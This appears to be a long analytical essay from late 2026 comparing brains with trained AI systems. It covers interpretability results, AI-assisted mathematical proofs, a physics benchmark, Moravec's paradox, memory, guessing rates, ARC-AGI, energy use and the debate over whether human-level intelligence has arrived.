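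Other results suggest that the effect of damage depends on where it happens. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. Facts are more spread out. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This looks like the degeneracy biologists find in animals, although nobody selected these models for surviving damage.

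### Copied from people or forced by the task?

A structure found in both brains and trained networks may be one that intelligence requires, but the overlap alone doesn't prove it. People can put into words and reason about only a small part of what their brains process. According to global workspace theory, the brain makes this part widely available to its other systems. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report a striking parallel in language models, where a small set of internal representations is available for report and flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

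Perhaps any system that reasons step by step needs something like a workspace. But language models learn from human writing, and people can write only about what reaches their own workspace, so a network trained to reproduce that writing might pick up the same division. Gurnee and colleagues also started from properties psychologists had identified in people, which made them more likely to find similarities than differences. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues wrote commentaries on the paper, but questions from Dehaene and Naccache had also influenced it while it was in progress, so the comparison with the brain helped to shape the study.

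Researchers can separate these explanations by studying networks trained without human writing. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small network trained only on computer-generated sums had learned to add by rotation, much like the clock method in language models. It can't have copied this from people, who don't add that way, so the method must come from the task and the type of network. Nobody has done an equivalent study for the workspace. Finding a workspace in a program like AlphaZero, which learned without human games, would be much better evidence that reasoning requires one.

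### Does a capable system have to be messy?

If mess were necessary, making a network tidier should make it less capable. None of these experiments found that. The tidy skull network draws the same skull as the messy one, and the arithmetic network learned faster when its training rewarded regular patterns. These experiments therefore don't support the structure claim, though the networks are tiny and mess might still become necessary closer to human level.

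The evidence fits better with mess being a by-product of the search, though not of blind search in particular. Picbreeder's random mutations led to a tidy network, while gradient descent, which isn't blind, produced the messy one. Evolution towards a fixed picture also produced bloated networks. In each messy case, the search scored only how close the output was to a fixed target, as Thompson did with his tone detector. Nothing in that score favours a tidy solution, so any pressure towards one has to come from something else in the training.

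Trained systems are also less messy than they looked in 2023, at least neuron by neuron. The finding that the largest Gemma model needs 286,000 neurons for a single token doesn't contradict this, because a system can be very large and still orderly, like a telephone directory. Nobody could write 286,000 working parts by hand, which is good evidence for the design claim. But the structure claim also requires the parts to be irregular and tangled, and they appear less tangled as researchers' tools improve.

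## What can engineered systems do now, and where do evolved ones still lead?

The two skull networks show that systems with very different internal structures can produce the same output, so a system's structure is a poor guide to how much it can do. People have to test it on tasks to find out. In late 2026, engineered systems are strongest where a computer can check the result, most clearly in mathematics.

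### Proofs and calculations

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes there are below any number *x*. If the hypothesis is true, then for *x* above 2,657 the estimate is never wrong by more than

√x · ln x / 8π

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula's error there can't exceed 1.1 million.

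Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt on the problem that August, in which Claude failed but made progress on a related question. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs accepted every step.

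Alpöge's share of the work matters here because his brain evolved. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. He chose to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the real setting that resembled it. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Their proof descends from an older argument that depends on counting how often a solution repeats. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Claude proposed a substitute, a long chain of operations called theta lifts. The chain has about √X links for a sum of length X, or about a thousand links for a sum of a million terms.

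OpenAI's models have needed much less guidance. In October the company released results on 372 open problems, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. It made progress on 9% of them, including about 6% that it solved completely. The paper very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

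Later that month OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply, but the conjecture implies that they can't do so for long. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, people had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension by inventing an auxiliary equation. A Lean version of the proof followed a day later. Two other well-known conjectures follow from the result.

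The same announcement included a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, as Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reported. This hypothesis says that the work needed to solve the hardest SAT problems grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers had assumed it, so here a model overturned what most experts believed. (The result leaves open whether P = NP, which matters for the intractability theorem.)

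The Riemann proof draws on a great deal of earlier number theory, so a sceptic could say that these systems only recombine what people already know. But in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said the problem was valuable because solving it would almost certainly take a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes this remark and adds that Tao had more recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. If connecting separate areas counted as original when people expected to do it, it should still count now that a person and a machine have done it.

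The one advantage people still have here is that they want to know *why* the hypothesis is true. Alpöge's written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and mathematicians expect to spend years extracting the ideas. OpenAI calls its own manuscripts "a form of raw research data". It isn't clear how long this advantage will last, since models can also help shorten and explain proofs.

### Fifty unpublished physics problems

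Famous problems are a biased sample, because companies announce the ones their models solve. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, chose their problems in advance. They asked specialists for calculations related to current research, with unpublished answers that nobody could guess. One problem was to calculate a quantity called the Page time in a model of a black hole. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions, so an expert has to find that paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions and write a program to solve them. That took one of the paper's own authors about a day.

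Chandra and colleagues converted the answers to numbers so that a program could mark them, and gave each AI agent one attempt. Every agent could write and run code. In one version of the test, the agents could also search the web.

| Agent's model | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
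| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra at first seemed to have made several more mistakes, but when the specialists looked again, they found the mistakes in their own solutions. With only 50 problems, a system with a true success rate of 90% could still score 49. Even 90% would be remarkable, since no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set.

Losing web search made little difference, so the models must have memorized much of the literature. Some errors came from relying too heavily on that literature. Opus found a relevant paper and used its starting values instead of the ones in the question, a mistake it didn't make without web search. Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas in the four-dimensional problem. These errors fit Karpathy's suspicion that stored facts hinder models when a problem is slightly unusual, although the best model avoided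 them.

Chandra and colleagues describe the set as "turn-the-crank" problems, which come late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and asked a good question about it. Their impression, which they did not measure, is that agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard, and that the new problems agents suggest focus on details people find dull. A sense of what is interesting plausibly owes something to evolved curiosity. A simpler explanation for the agents' weakness is that training rewards what a computer can mark, and nobody can quickly mark a choice of question.

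Scores on broad exams have risen just as rapidly. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions from specialists in many subjects. The best score was 8% in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools.

Engineered systems are also getting better at longer practical work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated Bun into the programming language Rust in 11 days. Bun runs JavaScript code outside a web browser and had about 535,000 lines. A person working alone would have needed far longer. But translating a program is unusually well defined, because the old version shows what the new one should do. It is much harder to decide what to build for customers who don't yet know what they want.

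### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s, Hans Moravec noticed that computers could play draughts or do well on intelligence tests but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as *Moravec's paradox*. He argued that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and selection has refined those skills so thoroughly that we use them without effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, so we are bad at it, and that is the only reason it seems difficult. On this view, the older a skill is, the harder it should be to engineer.

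In 2026, a machine helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, while most homes still had no machine that could clear the table. This seems to confirm that engineered systems can contribute to advanced mathematics before they can do common household chores.

Household robots are improving, but from a low level. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 long chores in a simulated home and supplied 10,000 recordings of people doing them by remote control. The winning entry scored 26%, including credit for partly finished chores. That result is a year old, and robot learning is moving quickly, so it is a baseline rather than a measure of current ability. The simulation also left out much of what makes real objects hard to handle, such as the feel of a slippery plate.

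Driving fits the paradox less well. In 2004, the best robot car in an American government race covered about seven miles of a desert course roughly 140 miles long. By 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company found that the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. Waymo limits where its cars go and has staff who can advise them remotely, but the cars still have to see and react in busy streets, which are old animal skills. They also use laser pulses to measure distances all round the car, which no animal does.

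Driving is a simpler movement problem than it looks, because it involves controlling only steering, brakes and power while avoiding contact. A hand has more than twenty joints and skin full of sensors, and it has to touch the objects it handles. The difficulty may therefore lie in contact between objects rather than in movement itself.

Besides the age of a skill, two other factors could also explain why machines do better at mathematics than at manual tasks. Text contains far more about mathematics than about how to use one's hands, so models have more data to learn from. Mathematical work is also easier to check. A computer can mark a proof in minutes and let a model try again a million times, whereas a person has to clean up when a robot drops a glass.

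Moravec's explanation and the checking explanation usually predict the same thing, because old skills tend to be physical. Their predictions differ for skills that are recent but hard to check. Williams imagines a world where AI solves the hardest mathematics problems but struggles to plan a wedding or produce a podcast, neither of which is an ancient animal skill. If models go on having trouble with those tasks, checking is the better explanation, though planning a wedding also draws on a much older feeling for other people. Vision also provides some evidence for the checking explanation. It is one of the oldest skills, yet neural networks learned to classify photographs in 2012, once they had a large collection of labelled pictures. That was long before they could do research mathematics.

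Engineered systems therefore still lag behind evolved ones in physical skill, though they are catching up faster in driving than in handling objects. Nobody has traced this gap to a particular structure that brains have and robots lack. Evolution surely gives animals a good start, as the newborn zebra shows, but a shortage of data would also leave robots behind.

### Learning on the job

A new employee is usually much more useful after six months, but a language model doesn't improve this way unless someone retrains it. Its notes and the text in front of it help a lot, but a clerk with excellent notes and no memory of last week would still be at a disadvantage, especially in work that people learn by doing.

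Forming lasting memories is the best candidate for a gap caused by missing evolved structure, since we know which brain structure is involved. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation but soon forgot that it had taken place. A comment in the discussion at Daily Nous likens language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, another condition in which people can't form lasting memories.

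There is also a theory of why a brain needs a separate part for this. Repeatedly training an ordinary neural network on one new fact often damages what it learned before. In 1995 the psychologist James McClelland and two colleagues proposed that the brain avoids this problem by learning at two speeds. In their theory, the hippocampus records an experience at once and replays it later, often during sleep, mixed with other memories. The cortex then absorbs it slowly, without overwriting the rest.

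That account suggests the missing structure is useful, but it also reduces it to a principle that engineers already use. DeepMind's game-playing programs of the 2010s stored their recent experiences and trained on random samples of them, for much the same reason. Companies could retrain their language models on each day's conversations in a similar way. Some of their reasons for not doing so have little to do with brains. Customers want privacy, a model that changes daily is hard to test for safety, and strangers could deliberately teach it bad habits.

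Models are narrowing the practical gap with brains as they handle longer texts and keep better notes. They have made less progress on the deeper problem of turning notes into skill. Brains show that this problem can be solved, but the messy details of the hippocampus may have little to do with why their solution works.

### Knowing when to say "I don't know"

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know something. It counts the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and calculates

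wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If each model failed on 40 questions out of 100, Astra would give about 24 false answers and Argon one or two.

All four are neural networks that learned mostly from text, and none has anything like an evolved brain. So the lack of evolved structure can't explain why one of them guesses about fifteen times as often as another. Training is a more likely cause. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points, while admitting ignorance is worth nothing. If a wrong answer costs a point, the same guess is worth

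0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8

and a model does better to admit that it doesn't know. Companies can choose which behaviour to reward, and the low rates show that the gap can close quickly when they do.

A low rate doesn't prove good self-knowledge, because a model could get one by refusing too often. A commenter at Daily Nous suggests a more demanding standard, noting that a philosophy professor can say roughly where an answer is likely to be weak. There is evidence that models have fallen short of this. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes a 2025 study in which people and language models judged how reliable news sources were. Their verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave firm verdicts.

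An animal that is sure of the wrong thing may die of it, which could be why people evolved to be cautious. That doesn't mean a machine needs the same history, and people are not very reliable themselves, as Marcus's eyewitnesses show.

### Games without instructions

François Chollet, who defined intelligence as the efficient acquisition of skills, designed a series of tests called ARC-AGI to measure it. The original puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle uses a different rule, so memorizing old ones shouldn't help much. The rules rely on ideas that infants seem to have very early, such as the idea that objects persist and can be counted. If evolution gives children these ideas, the puzzles ought to favour evolved minds.

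The ARC-AGI puzzles stayed hard for AI systems for about five years. Then in December 2024 an OpenAI model called o3 scored 76% on the first version, and 88% with much more computing. Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version in 2025, and within a year the best score on it rose from a few per cent to over 80%.

The third version, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and how to win, and the scoring penalizes wasted moves. People with no training could finish the games, while the leading models of the time scored below 1%. Much stronger models have come out since, so that score shouldn't be used to measure what AI can do in December. But it showed that a system could do expert-level work and still fail at a simple game without instructions.

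The first two versions suggest that such gaps start wide and then close fast, but it is less clear why they close. Companies added long chains of reasoning, which also helped with many other problems. They could also generate millions of practice puzzles, which is closer to cramming. Neither method gave the models an infant's inherited ideas, at least not on purpose. Games that nobody prepared for are still the better test, but only while they are new.

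### Twenty watts

A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. If it performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate, it performs 5 × 10¹³ per joule. A data centre training a large model performs about 5 × 10¹¹ per joule, a hundred times fewer. This comparison is only a rough guide, because nobody knows how to equate an operation in a brain with one in a chip.

Training shows the largest difference. At that rate, the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that went into Grok 4 took

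5 × 10²⁶ / 5 × 10¹¹ = 10¹⁵ joules, or about 280 million kilowatt-hours

A brain uses about 3,200 kilowatt-hours from birth to age 18, so training the model took as much energy as 90,000 brains use in that time. But a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes without repeating the learning that every child has to do.

The comparison is closer for individual tasks. Astra's physics answers cost $2.33 each. If OpenAI spent all of that on electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, each answer used 23 kilowatt-hours, nearly 50 times what an expert's brain uses in a day. The true figure is probably much lower, because the price also has to cover chips, buildings and staff. If electricity made up a tenth of the price, an answer would use about as much energy as the expert's whole body does in a day.

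Engineers understand much of the difference. Most chips keep their memory and arithmetic units apart and spend much of their energy moving numbers between them. A synapse stores a connection's strength and applies it to the signal in the same place. Most neurons are also silent at any moment, while an ordinary chip multiplies every number it is given. This gap is therefore more clearly due to the way brains are built than the others are. But both features are simple enough to describe in a sentence, and engineers have built experimental chips that copy them. Trained networks may suit such chips, since Tigges and colleagues could switch off 92% of the neuron activations in parts of a model with little effect.

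Improvements in chips and training methods are reducing the energy needed per result, but total use keeps rising because companies put the savings into more computation. A machine that uses a thousand times more energy than a person can still do the same work. Energy use therefore matters to people who equate intelligence with efficiency or who pay for the electricity, but it has much less bearing on whether a human-level system is possible.

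### Has human-level intelligence arrived?

Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that engineered systems had reached human-level intelligence, before they could cite that year's mathematical results. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes the three levels of evidence they used. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. At the second, a system wins gold medals at academic olympiads and solves doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two. The Riemann proof is a good candidate for the third, though Alpöge deserves part of the credit.

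Their best argument is that we should hold language models to the same standards as people. We judge whether people understand something by what they say and how they solve problems, without examining their brains, and we accept much weaker evidence from them than language models have already given. We also don't expect people to be good at everything. An octopus can control eight arms independently, and nobody thinks less of human intelligence because we can't.

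Several philosophers at Daily Nous were unconvinced. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then call it bias when critics include tasks that involve movement. This is a fair criticism of the definition, because whether the gap in household robotics counts against the claim depends on whether those tasks are included. Will Conner objected that a general intelligence should be able to form new goals when its situation changes. Chen and colleagues had answered this with the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine giving accurate answers but only when asked. Conner wanted a reason to accept that such an oracle would be *generally* intelligent, which the example alone doesn't provide.

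In a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version on Marcus's site, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that Chen and colleagues mistake success on tests for the flexibility that "general intelligence" originally meant. Their best argument is that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason about people. Two systems can give the same answers throughout a test because the questions resemble their training, then differ completely on a question that doesn't.

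This is a good reason to distrust any single test, as the models that used five-dimensional formulas in a four-dimensional problem illustrate, but a weaker reason to reject the conclusion altogether. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter for the original meaning of general intelligence, which the pair defined in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That definition is also about behaviour, so it calls for more varied tests but doesn't require a particular kind of internal process.

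Some of their evidence is also out of date. They wrote that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, and that the mathematical successes were mostly quick recombinations of known techniques on problems that were sometimes just obscure, but the Riemann hypothesis is well known. They also cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But productivity depends on how fast firms reorganize as well as on what AI can do, and Chen and colleagues reply that profit was never part of the definition of intelligence.

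Their points about reliability and goals have held up better. Two leading models still guess at at least half the questions they can't answer, and the OpenLife agents did poorly when they had to find their own work.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about learning. Chen and colleagues compare a model with an individual, and no individual can do every job. But most people could learn many jobs given a few years, and today's models can't do that without someone retraining them. This is a serious gap if general intelligence means what a system could learn to do. If it means what a system can do with a problem in front of it, Henry Molaison is a useful precedent. After his operation, psychologists measured his IQ at 112, slightly higher than before, and the people who worked with him never doubted that he was intelligent.
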